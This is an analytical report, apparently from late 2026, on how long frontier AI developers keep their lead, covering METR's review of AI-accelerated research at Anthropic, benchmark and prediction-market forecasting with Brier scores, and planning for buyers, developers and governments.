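Gan uses a δ of 10.6% in his calibration, and halving it represents much better secrecy. Lifland and colleagues ran their model with a 1.2-fold speed-up in May and a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, which gives a rough value for f. The best public score rose by about 13 points between those dates, so each point corresponded to about 2.7% faster research. At 1.9 points a month, that makes f about 5%. The table also shows a value three times as high, in case AI comes to do most of the research work.

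| f | δ | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months | Calendar lag after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.6% | 4.1 points | 2.9 points | 1.4 months |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.6 points | 5.5 points | 2.5 months |
| 15% | 10.6% | 7.4 points | 9.7 points | 3.0 months |
| 15% | 5.3% | 10.2 points | 18.3 points | 4.4 months |

With the rough 2026 value of f, the lead halves in a year, or stays about the same in points if secrecy improves. In the third row, the gap grows by 70%, but the follower is still only three months behind because the leader now covers more points each month. The lead lasts clearly longer only in the last row, where feedback is strong and secrecy is good.

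The example also shows why a follower's own AI matters. At 2.7% per point, a developer 5.7 points behind the leader would still get about a 1.5-fold speed-up from its own models, compared with the leader's 1.7-fold.

Neither parameter is well known. The estimate of f combines a speed-up at one company with public scores from several, and Gan's δ comes from a scenario. The feedback may also strengthen with time. In Gan's calibration, the first model that automates machine-learning engineering is followed, at full speed, 18 months later by one that surpasses human scientists in every field, and research on a given amount of compute becomes ten times as fast in between. If two developers with equal compute followed that path, one slightly behind the other, his parameters imply that diffusion would shrink the gap for about the first 12 months and feedback would widen it for the last six. That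 result assumes diffusion stays at 10.6% a month while everything else accelerates. But AI could also help followers work out the leader's methods faster, which would delay or prevent the turning point.

### What METR found at Anthropic

A METR team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly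 as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's two explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration is not real.

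METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR also found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

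Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These are the most serious omissions for judging leads, because the missing information would help show whether the speed-up can continue. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

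What a company publishes can also differ from what it believes. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the private version of the same report that it had plausibly passed that factor, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. In its amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

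METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with its rivals, so even an accurate estimate would not show whether anyone's lead had grown. Public scores suggest that it had not, since the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were tied on ECI in both June and November. Either OpenAI sped up too, or it had enough unreleased progress to keep up.

### What Anthropic and Google report about themselves

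Anthropic also measures how much of its research is done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did the work, and a separate Claude model graded AI's share of it on a scale proposed by Epoch AI.

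By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic's own model did the grading, so the 26% may be too high. The steep rise is harder to dismiss, because the model would presumably have overstated February's share too. But the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure the pace of research, which might hardly change if Claude took over the easiest quarter of the work.

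Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Although Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, Google credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

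A few weeks later, the Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu said recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement and the October report could both be true if AI's help only made up for ideas becoming harder to find, or if most of the effect came after the report. The October figures deserve more weight because they are measurements, although Google made them itself.

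If AI-run research already decided the order, Google should have been falling behind Anthropic that autumn. Instead, Google led both Arena's ranking and Artificial Analysis' index at some point in November. Neither ranking measures only capability, but a decisive advantage for Anthropic would probably have shown up in at least one of them.

### What would show that leads are lengthening

| Sign | Latest evidence | Visible from outside? |
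|---|---|---|
| Longer tenure | OpenAI has already had spells of 194 and 216 days in first place on ECI | Yes, but only after many months |
| Wider gap to second place | Close to zero on ECI in June and November 2026 | Yes, for released models |
| Longer delay between internal use and release | Finished models waited 218 days for GPT-4 and at most 114 for Claude Fable 5 | Only if the developer discloses dates |
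| Internal models further ahead of public ones | OpenAI and Anthropic each had a stronger unreleased model in November 2026 | Partly, from published loss curves and scores |

How long a developer stays first is the slowest sign to appear. Given OpenAI's earlier spells in first place, a new spell would have to last more than seven months to stand out. Even a developer that broke the November tie immediately could not exceed seven months before mid-June 2027. It could also stay first that long because its rivals were holding models back.

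The gap between first and second place can give an earlier warning. If the standard error of the difference between two scores is about one point, a gap of more than two points is unlikely to be due to chance. To count as a warning, the gap would need to widen over several releases from both companies, because a single new model often opens a gap that the next one closes. Benchmarks are also becoming less able to separate the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

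Anyone who looks only at public models can miss an acceleration. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when the internal models are added, which raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three such models in the charts that Kaplan published on 4 December. The models date from August, September and November, and Anthropic had released none of them. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Anthropic may have used the August model as a step towards Fable 5.2, which could be just as good as the August model, so the public was not necessarily four months behind. The lag is the time between the first internal model and the first public model to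 reach a given level, and calculating it requires dated scores for both.

Outsiders can get those scores only from the companies or from evaluators with inside access. If both companies keep publishing loss curves like those from Kaplan and Pachocki, readers can see whether each company's internal models are getting further ahead of its own products, though the curves only cover models before reinforcement learning. Anthropic has also proposed measures for developers to publish, and it plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor them. Those measures don't include the delay between internal use and release, which would reveal more about the length of a lead than AI's share of research or the allocation of compute.

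## Forecasting who will lead and scoring the forecasts

Outsiders learn about most internal models late or not at all, so a forecast of who will lead has to start from how often the leader has changed. The forecaster then adjusts that rate for what is known about each company. In August 2026, a respected research firm made such an adjustment for Google and was badly wrong.

### The base rate

After GPT-4, the median model stayed first on the ECI for about seven weeks, as The Decoder reported. If a leader is equally likely to lose its place in any week, the chance that it still leads after t weeks is:

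chance of still leading = 0.5^(t/7)

This gives 30% after 12 weeks and 8% after 26.

A company is more likely than a single model to stay first, because it keeps the lead when its own new model replaces the old one. By the June 2026 scores, this happened in eight of the 15 changes after GPT-4 lost the lead. The other seven changes, in which a different company took the lead, took place over 837 days, or one every 120 days on average. The data-visualisation group Globaia counts 12 changes of company from GPT-4's release to late 2026. Leaving out the change in which GPT-4 lost the lead, that is 11 in about 1,000 days, or one every 91 days.

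| Who is first on the ECI | Assumed rate of loss | Still first after 4 weeks | After 12 weeks | After 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Half lose first place within 7 weeks | 67% | 30% | 8% |
| A company, data to June 2026 | One change every 120 days | 79% | 50% | 22% |
| A company, data to late 2026 | One change every 91 days | 74% | 40% | 14% |

The last two rows may differ partly because Epoch AI recalculates old scores. They also don't show a large difference between companies. Up to June 2026, OpenAI lost first place about once per 223 days in the lead, while Anthropic and Google lost it once per 42. At those rates, OpenAI would have a 69% chance of still leading 12 weeks after a date when it was first, and either rival would have a 14% chance. These estimates are based on only seven changes of leader, which is very few.

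It is also doubtful that a leader's chance of being overtaken stays constant. If it did, about 23% of leading models would last more than 15 weeks. None of the 15 models that took and lost first place between February 2024 and June 2026 lasted that long, and the probability of that happening by chance is about 2%. Companies release new models every one to three months, so a new leader is probably safer in its first weeks than the formula implies, and one that has led for three months is probably less safe. How long a model leads also depends on the size of its lead and how fast the field is advancing. GPT-4 led for 50 weeks, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 led Arena's text ranking for four days in autumn 2026 before Gemini 4 Argon passed it (杨, 2026, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*).

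### Google from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was arguably the best model in the world, and OpenAI declared a code red in response. Google's position on the Artificial Analysis index changed quickly over the following year, and it also depended a good deal on the version of the index.

| Date or version | Google's model | Score | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 48 | GPT-5.2 at 50, Claude Opus 4.5 at 49 |
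| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | Claude Opus 4.6 at 53 |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | GPT-6 Astra at 53, GPT-6.1 Sol at 52 |
| 28 October 2026, version 5.0 | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, GPT-6 Astra at 57 |
| 28 October 2026, version 5.0 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, GPT-6 Astra at 57 |

The first two rows come from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* and *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. By September, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score had dropped from 57 to 30 because Artificial Analysis had made the index harder.

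Google still shared first place with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). In May, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June, but Google never released it. On 5 August, Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced Demis Hassabis as the day-to-day head of Google DeepMind. According to Constantin's *Google DeepMind shakeup* (2026), four of Google's best-known engineers, including Gemini's technical co-leads Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, left the same day to found a start-up called Discovery Loop.

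Two days later, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and that its odds of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero". They put Gemini in eighth or ninth place, using Artificial Analysis data. Stratechery's *Nvidia's Risky Business*, published five days after the forecast, described Google as "no one's bet" at the frontier.

Google released Argon 54 days after the forecast and Carbon 82 days after it. Carbon took first place on the index.

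#### What SemiAnalysis got right and what it missed

SemiAnalysis had correctly pointed out that Google had lost many of its reinforcement learning researchers, was short of compute, and had models that were weak at programming. 爱范儿's *给 Gemini 道歉，请自觉排队* (2026) reports that Arthur Douillard, a DeepMind researcher, later agreed that some of the criticisms had been true at the time. His team had printed the SemiAnalysis article and kept it on their desks as a reminder.

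But these problems were weak evidence about Gemini 4, because Google was already building it. On 22 July, 16 days before the forecast, Pichai told investors that Google had begun its most ambitious pretraining run so far and was concentrating compute on it. Kavukcuoglu later said that while one group at DeepMind finishes a release, two others work on the next two generations. 爱范儿 concludes that Gemini 4 had been in development for at least a year. Researchers who left in August may therefore have already done much of their work on it, and any harm to Google from their departure is more likely to appear in a later generation.

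The best counterargument SemiAnalysis could find to its own view was that new leaders might rebuild Google's team from scratch, perhaps by buying a start-up. It rejected this because it thought Google's slow and timid culture would remain. But Google didn't need to rebuild the team to finish a model it was already training.

A different diagnosis would have led to a less extreme forecast. Stratechery suggested that Google trailed in programming because Hassabis cared more about world models, which represent how the physical world behaves, than about code. A company can change its priorities much faster than its culture. Kavukcuoglu's explanation was that the team had focused on the smaller Flash models, which are quicker to improve. APPSO's *给Gemini道歉，请自觉排队* (2026), a version of 爱范儿's article, credits the improvement in programming to post-training on real engineering tasks. Much of this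 comes from executives explaining a success afterwards, so it is uncertain which change mattered most. Pichai's statement is better evidence because he made it before anyone knew the result.

#### Where Google still trailed

Argon's tie with GPT-6 Astra did not put Google clearly back at the frontier. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Argon scored 57% on a test of work in a computer terminal, behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 (64%), Claude Opus 5.5 (60%) and Astra (59%). Argon answered 50% of factual questions correctly, against 63% for Astra, although it was far more likely to decline questions it could not answer. It used more than twice as many tokens per task as Astra, and at first only selected users could try it. *Gemini 4能追回多少？* (黄, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Argon did less well in real work than on benchmarks. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 5.0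 of its index in late October, Argon fell seven points behind Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (老编聊科技, 2026) notes that 60% of the new index's weight is on private questions or hidden answers.

Carbon is therefore the better evidence against the forecast. It led Claude Opus 5.5 by a single point and came first in four of the nine component tests. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked it second to Opus 5.5 as a programming agent and behind several models in office work. Google also released it to selected users first. In mid-November, Carbon and Argon held the top two places on Arena, four points apart, which IT之家 treats as a tie. On the ECI, however, OpenAI and Anthropic had the two best public models that month, so a defender of the forecast could have cited that index to argue that Google was still behind.

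Dylan Patel, who co-wrote SemiAnalysis's August article "Gemini is Cooked", apologised after the first tests of Carbon. On 20 November the firm published a mock apology form addressed to Hassabis, which crossed out the "is" in the headline so that it read "Gemini Cooked".

The firm had also forecast in July that Meta and SpaceXAI would both probably pass Google in model quality by the end of 2026, a prediction that has received less attention. By mid-November, the evidence was mostly against it. Meta's Muse Wonder was 15 points behind Carbon on Arena, although Muse Wonder and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 both beat Carbon on Artificial Analysis' office-work test.

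### Two different two-horse races

The two commentators who each saw a two-horse race in late 2026 had this whole episode behind them, and still disagreed about Google.

| | Parekh, 26 November | Pejic, 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic and Google |
| Models | Tied at 174 on the ECI | No capability score |
| Money | Yearly revenue rates of $81 billion and about $70 billion, and similar valuations | Access to capital, with OpenAI's quarterly operating loss 24 times Anthropic's |
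| Compute | Commitments of about $895 billion and $750 billion | Google's ownership of its chips and cloud |
| Customers | The same list price for the top models | Anthropic's lead in business spending, and Google's reach through search and phones |

Parekh mainly measured where the two companies stood that week, while Pejic was more concerned with who could afford to keep building models. Both could be right, because OpenAI could have one of the two best models in 2026 and still run short of money in 2028.

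Neither gave a date or a probability, so nobody can score their forecasts. Pejic could make his view testable by stating, for example, the probability that OpenAI will have one of the top two models on the ECI at the end of 2027.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests language models on questions from a prediction market, defines it as:

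Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

On the prediction market Polymarket, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. On 13 October 2026, the price implied a 70% chance that Google would have the best AI model at the end of the month, according to 吳's *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (2026). Anthropic was at 23% and OpenAI was below 1%. Google won, so the 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If Google had lost, the forecast would have scored 0.49.

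Forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating the probability they believe. For a forecaster who believes the chance is 70%, the expected score is 0.21 if they state 70%, 0.25 if they state 50%, and 0.30 if they state 100%.

| Forecast | Date | Probability | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis: Google reaches the state of the art again | 7 August 2026 | 0% | Yes, on Artificial Analysis' index | 1.00 |
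| FutureSearch: Gemini 4 reaches the top five on that index by the end of 2027 | August 2026 | 64% | Reached first place | 0.13, if the question resolves yes |
| Polymarket: Google is first at the end of October | 13 October 2026 | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Polymarket: OpenAI is first at the end of February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 15.5% | No | 0.02 |

These scores can't be used to rank the four forecasters, because their questions were not equally hard. A single result is also weak evidence of how good most forecasts were. A forecaster who gave Google a 5% chance could have been unlucky, since events with a 5% probability should happen one time in 20, but a forecast of zero is wrong if the event happens even once.

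FutureSearch had much the same information as SemiAnalysis but reached a very different number. It put the chance of a general release of Gemini 4 by the end of 2027 at about 90%, and the chance that the model would then reach the top five at about 72%. Multiplying the two gives 65%, which it lowered to 64% for consistency with related forecasts. It considered the departures, but also that Google's previous two flagship models had both gone straight to first place on the index. A top-five place is easier to reach than first place but still demanding, because the index lists several settings of the same model separately and rivals' variants can fill most of the places. The question also requires a general release, which Carbon did not have at launch.

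### How prediction markets have done

Polymarket and Kalshi both offer monthly contracts on the best AI model and settle them by Arena's text ranking. Polymarket traders bet on a company, while Kalshi traders bet on a particular model. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) lists the results.

| Month | Winning company on Polymarket | Winning model on Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
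| August to October 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | None of those listed |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | None of those listed |
| October 2026 | Google | None of those listed |

The winning company changed only twice in 15 months. OpenAI never won, although it led the ECI for most of the period up to June 2026. Someone who bet on these contracts using the ECI would have lost nearly every month.

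In three of the last four months, Kalshi had not listed the winning model. A forecaster can name the likely companies months ahead, but the winning model may not exist yet.

The markets have to beat a simple rule, which is to give last month's winner an 86% chance of winning again. Last month's winner did win again in 12 of 14 months, so the rule would have had a Brier score of about 0.12. But it fails when the winner changes, which is when a forecast is most useful. When Google became the new winner in October, the rule would have given it at most a 14% chance and scored at least 0.74, whereas Polymarket's traders took Argon's release into account and scored 0.09.

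One good month does not show that the market is reliable. Even for a perfectly honest forecaster, luck would typically move the average score over 14 such months by about 0.07 in either direction. Distinguishing a good forecaster from a mediocre one would take several years of monthly contracts.

When the price is read also matters. In February 2025, when xAI won, OpenAI's price began near 20% and was 15.5% a day before settlement and 0.05% an hour before, according to Polyguana's *Will OpenAI have the top AI model on February 28?*. Prices from the last hour look almost perfectly accurate because traders can see the ranking by then. Google's 97% on 24 November 2026, six days before settlement, is also of little use to anyone planning months ahead. A fair comparison uses prices from a fixed time before settlement, such as 30 days.

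#### Calibration

Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Fifteen monthly contracts are too few to test this for AI, so the best evidence comes from politics. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared markets with poll-based models in the 2024 American elections, using Brier scores, where lower is better. Across 56 state and district contracts, Polymarket scored 0.040 and Kalshi 0.041, better than The Economist's model (0.046) and FiveThirtyEight's (0.053). On the national presidential race alone, a harder question, Polymarket scored 0.166 and Kalshi 0.185, about four times worse. A Brier score therefore means little without a comparison on the same events.

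*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket varies with the subject, the time left and the size of trades. Political prices tended to be too close to 50%, so favourites won more often than their prices implied. AI contracts may not share this bias, partly because they attract far fewer traders than political markets. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) notes that theory and experience both suggest that markets are more accurate when they have more bettors. Trading in Polymarket's monthly AI contract fell from $36 million in December 2025 to $4 million in October 2026, which is a reason to trust its recent prices somewhat less.

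### A form for a usable forecast

A forecast that someone can later score needs a measure, a date and a probability. It also needs a list of events that would change the probability, written before any of them happens. An example is a forecast of whether Google will still lead Arena in the spring.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | The company with the first-ranked model on Arena's text ranking, with style control off and ties settled by Polymarket's rules |
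| Date | Noon in New York on 31 March 2027 |
| Probability | 55% for Google |
| Would lower it to about 25% | A rival takes first place before the end of February |
| Would raise it to about 75% | Google releases a clearly better flagship model in February or March |
| Would cancel it | Arena closes the ranking or changes how it calculates scores |

The 55% starts from the monthly record. The winning company changed twice in 14 months, so the chance of keeping first place is about 6/7 for one month and (6/7)⁴, or 54%, for four. Google could lose first place and regain it, which adds a few points. It also had the top three models on 24 November, so a rival would have to beat all three. But the estimate should come down because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta will probably all release new models before March, and because 14 months is a short record. These adjustments roughly cancel out.

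The two revised probabilities are judgements, but by stating them the forecaster commits to a reaction. SemiAnalysis' forecast had no such list. If it had included "Google confirms that it is training a much larger model", Pichai's statement of 22 July would already have met that condition when the firm published.

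## Planning when the order may change within months

A 55% chance that Google will still lead Arena in March affects planners differently. A company that buys AI can change models in weeks, a developer has signed contracts that run into the 2030s, and a government may want the leader to slow down. Each needs to know which decisions would still be right if the leader changed.

### Buyers: the cost of switching

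Using the second-best model costs a buyer money, but so does switching. Suppose a company spends $200,000 a month on AI and chooses between two suppliers. Each leads half the time, by three ECI points on average, and the lead changes three or four times a year, roughly the historical rate. A switch costs $150,000 in testing, rewritten instructions and staff training. If the company spends $100,000 a year on a software layer that works with both suppliers, the cost of a switch falls to $30,000.

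| Value of one ECI point to the company | Yearly cost of staying with one supplier | Yearly cost of always switching | Yearly cost of switching with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 a month | $90,000 | $450,000 to $600,000 | $190,000 to $220,000 |
| $20,000 a month | $360,000 | $450,000 to $600,000 | $190,000 to $220,000 |
| $60,000 a month | $1.08 million | $450,000 to $600,000 | $190,000 to $220,000 |

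A company that gains little from a better model should stay with its current supplier. In the middle row, a supplier would have to discount a long contract by 6% to 7% to make it as cheap as the software layer. In the last row, the discount would have to be about 36%.

Staying with one supplier costs less if the company happens to choose the stronger one. If that supplier leads four fifths of the time, as OpenAI did until mid-2026, the company would trail for only 2.4 months a year and lose $144,000 in the middle row, but nobody could have been sure of this in advance. Switching also takes time, so if testing takes a month, a company that always switches still trails for three or four months a year and loses another $180,000 to $240,000 in the middle row.

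The value of a point is the hardest number to estimate. The best way to estimate it is to try both models on a sample of the company's own work and measure how much staff time the better one saves. The value may differ by department, since Raman and colleagues found that developers kept their advantages in particular categories. A company may do best with one supplier for programming and another for writing.

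#### How companies contract

Companies that avoid long commitments to one model may also use several at once. Axios reported in April 2026 that technology executives at several Wall Street banks were focused on offering their staff more than one model. This evidence is anecdotal and covers only a few large companies. Firmer evidence is that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, and that traffic on OpenRouter has spread across more developers.

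Cloud companies make switching easier by selling several developers' models through one service. Although Amazon invested early in Anthropic, it expanded its customers' access to OpenAI's models in April. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, notes that the chief executives of Amazon and Microsoft have said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier. He thinks both companies want to direct each customer to the right model at the right time. A buyer can sign a long contract with a cloud company and still change models if the contract lets it spend the money on any model the company sells.

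A buyer that chooses one developer should contract for access to all its new models. A contract for one named model gives the buyer no access to any new leading model, even one from the same developer.

### Developers: commitments that outlast a rank

At historical rates, a company that takes first place on the ECI has a 2% to 5% chance of holding it continuously for a year, while compute contracts often run for seven years. A developer can sensibly sign one if it expects to remain among the few companies with strong demand, but not if it could pay for the contract only by staying first.

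#### How much capacity to fix in advance

A chip under a long contract costs the same whether or not the developer uses it. A short-term chip costs more, but the developer pays only when it needs one. It should therefore commit to another chip only if:

chance of needing it > long-term price / short-term price

Suppose a developer will need 100,000 chips if it stays near the top and 60,000 if it drops back, and the odds are even. Short-term chips cost 50% more than chips it commits to in advance. It should commit to the 60,000 chips it will need in either case and rent the other 40,000 if it turns out to need them. Committing to those 40,000 would be cheaper on average only if the chance of needing them were above 1/1.5, or 67%, and here it is 50%. If short-term chips cost two and a half times as much as committed ones, the threshold drops to 40% and the developer should commit to all 100,000.

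Two considerations favour committing to more chips. Short-term chips may be unavailable when the developer needs them, especially if its rivals are short of chips too. The developer may also be able to rent out chips it doesn't need. If it can recover half their cost, the threshold in the first case falls from 67% to 50%, which makes the two options about equally good.

#### Choices that survive a change of rank

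A reserve model lets a developer respond to a rival within weeks, but it loses value quickly. At the mid-2026 pace of 1.9 ECI points a month, the public frontier would catch up with one that is three points ahead in about seven weeks. Safety testing can create a reserve as a side effect. In August 2026, Siegler wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back.

Security is useful at any rank, because even a developer in third place has methods and weights that lower-ranked developers want. Security does little to stop a rival that already has an equivalent method.

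Distinct strengths can also outlast an overall lead. Raman and colleagues model developers that divide their investment among several capabilities to win as many comparisons as possible. In one of their examples, two developers compete in two fields, and each gets four times as much as its rival from the same investment in its own stronger field. Each does best by putting all its investment into that field. If both are equally good at everything, they can end up making much the same model. A developer should therefore specialise where it has a lasting advantage, such as unusual data or long experience with a group of customers, rather than where it temporarily leads on a benchmark.

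A developer is betting that it will keep its rank if it signs fixed contracts sized to a leader's revenue, or relies on charging more because its model is the best. A simple test is whether it could still pay its suppliers after a year in third place.

### Spending a lead on caution

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had put off pretraining by at least six weeks to secure its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. The delay did not follow a security incident. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may not have been ahead of its rivals, but the delay reduced any lead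 it had. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January.

At the mid-2026 pace, the frontier moves about 2.6 ECI points in six weeks. Anthropic would fall behind by at most that much in that time, since it can continue post-training its existing models.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If each ECI point speeds up research by 2.7%, a rough estimate for 2026, then using models that are 14 days older slows research by about 2%, and a delay of 60 to 90 days slows it by 10% to 15%. A company could easily wait 14 days even if its rivals didn't, but it might lose ground if it alone waited 60 to 90.

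Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after news of the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reported the rise. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors accept delays, because they may have thought this one too short to matter.

#### Does a lead buy time?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that a leading company has more influence over other companies' standards. For example, when Anthropic recruits people who admire one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that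 a company that isn't leading can still have this influence, though less of it.

Mowshowitz (2026) discusses both admissions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic's effort to lead encourages others both to raise their standards and to race towards superintelligence. If the standards are still far too low, as he believes, the improvement in them does not justify the added racing.

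Others argue that a leader must move fast to keep its position. In 2025, OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. At a summit in Paris that year, Vice President Vance said that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. Amodei shares part of this concern. He opposes stopping development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he wants the United States to keep its export controls.

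In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri argues that durable leads are an illusion. He describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules to stay ahead. This makes sense only if extra speed creates a lasting lead, regulation seriously slows innovation, and being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. Since advantages disappear in months, he sees no sense in "sacrificing permanent safety for temporary speed".

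Abiri's case against the second assumption is weaker than his case against the first because, as he acknowledges, much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules. His argument also poses a difficulty for anyone who uses it to defend a pause, because if a lead lasts only a few months, the leader has only those months to spend on caution.

How long a leading developer can stop before being overtaken depends on the rival. Chinese developers trail by about seven months. If they depend heavily on the leader's discoveries, they would need longer than that to catch up after it stopped. Anthropic and OpenAI are so close that neither could stop for long without falling behind the other. A government that can slow all its domestic developers together therefore has more time than any one of them acting alone.

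The timing of a slowdown also matters. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* considers a scenario in which a leader and a follower six months behind both approach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader first pauses for 12 months while continuing safety research, it falls to 29%. But a rule that slows the leader whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling raises it to 97%, because the rule slows the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous, and lets a less careful follower catch up. These percentages are the scenario's assumptions and results, not forecasts, but they show why a government might prefer to use its lead early.

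### What the race models assume and find

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an influential model of how competition reduces caution. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level s between 0, which makes disaster certain, and 1, which removes all risk. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them.

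Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader's skill is greater by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, because its safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to cut its safety and overtake as long as s − Δ is no larger than (1 − e)s. The most caution the leader can afford is:

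leader's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. The leader can be more careful if it is further ahead or if losing would matter less to its rival.

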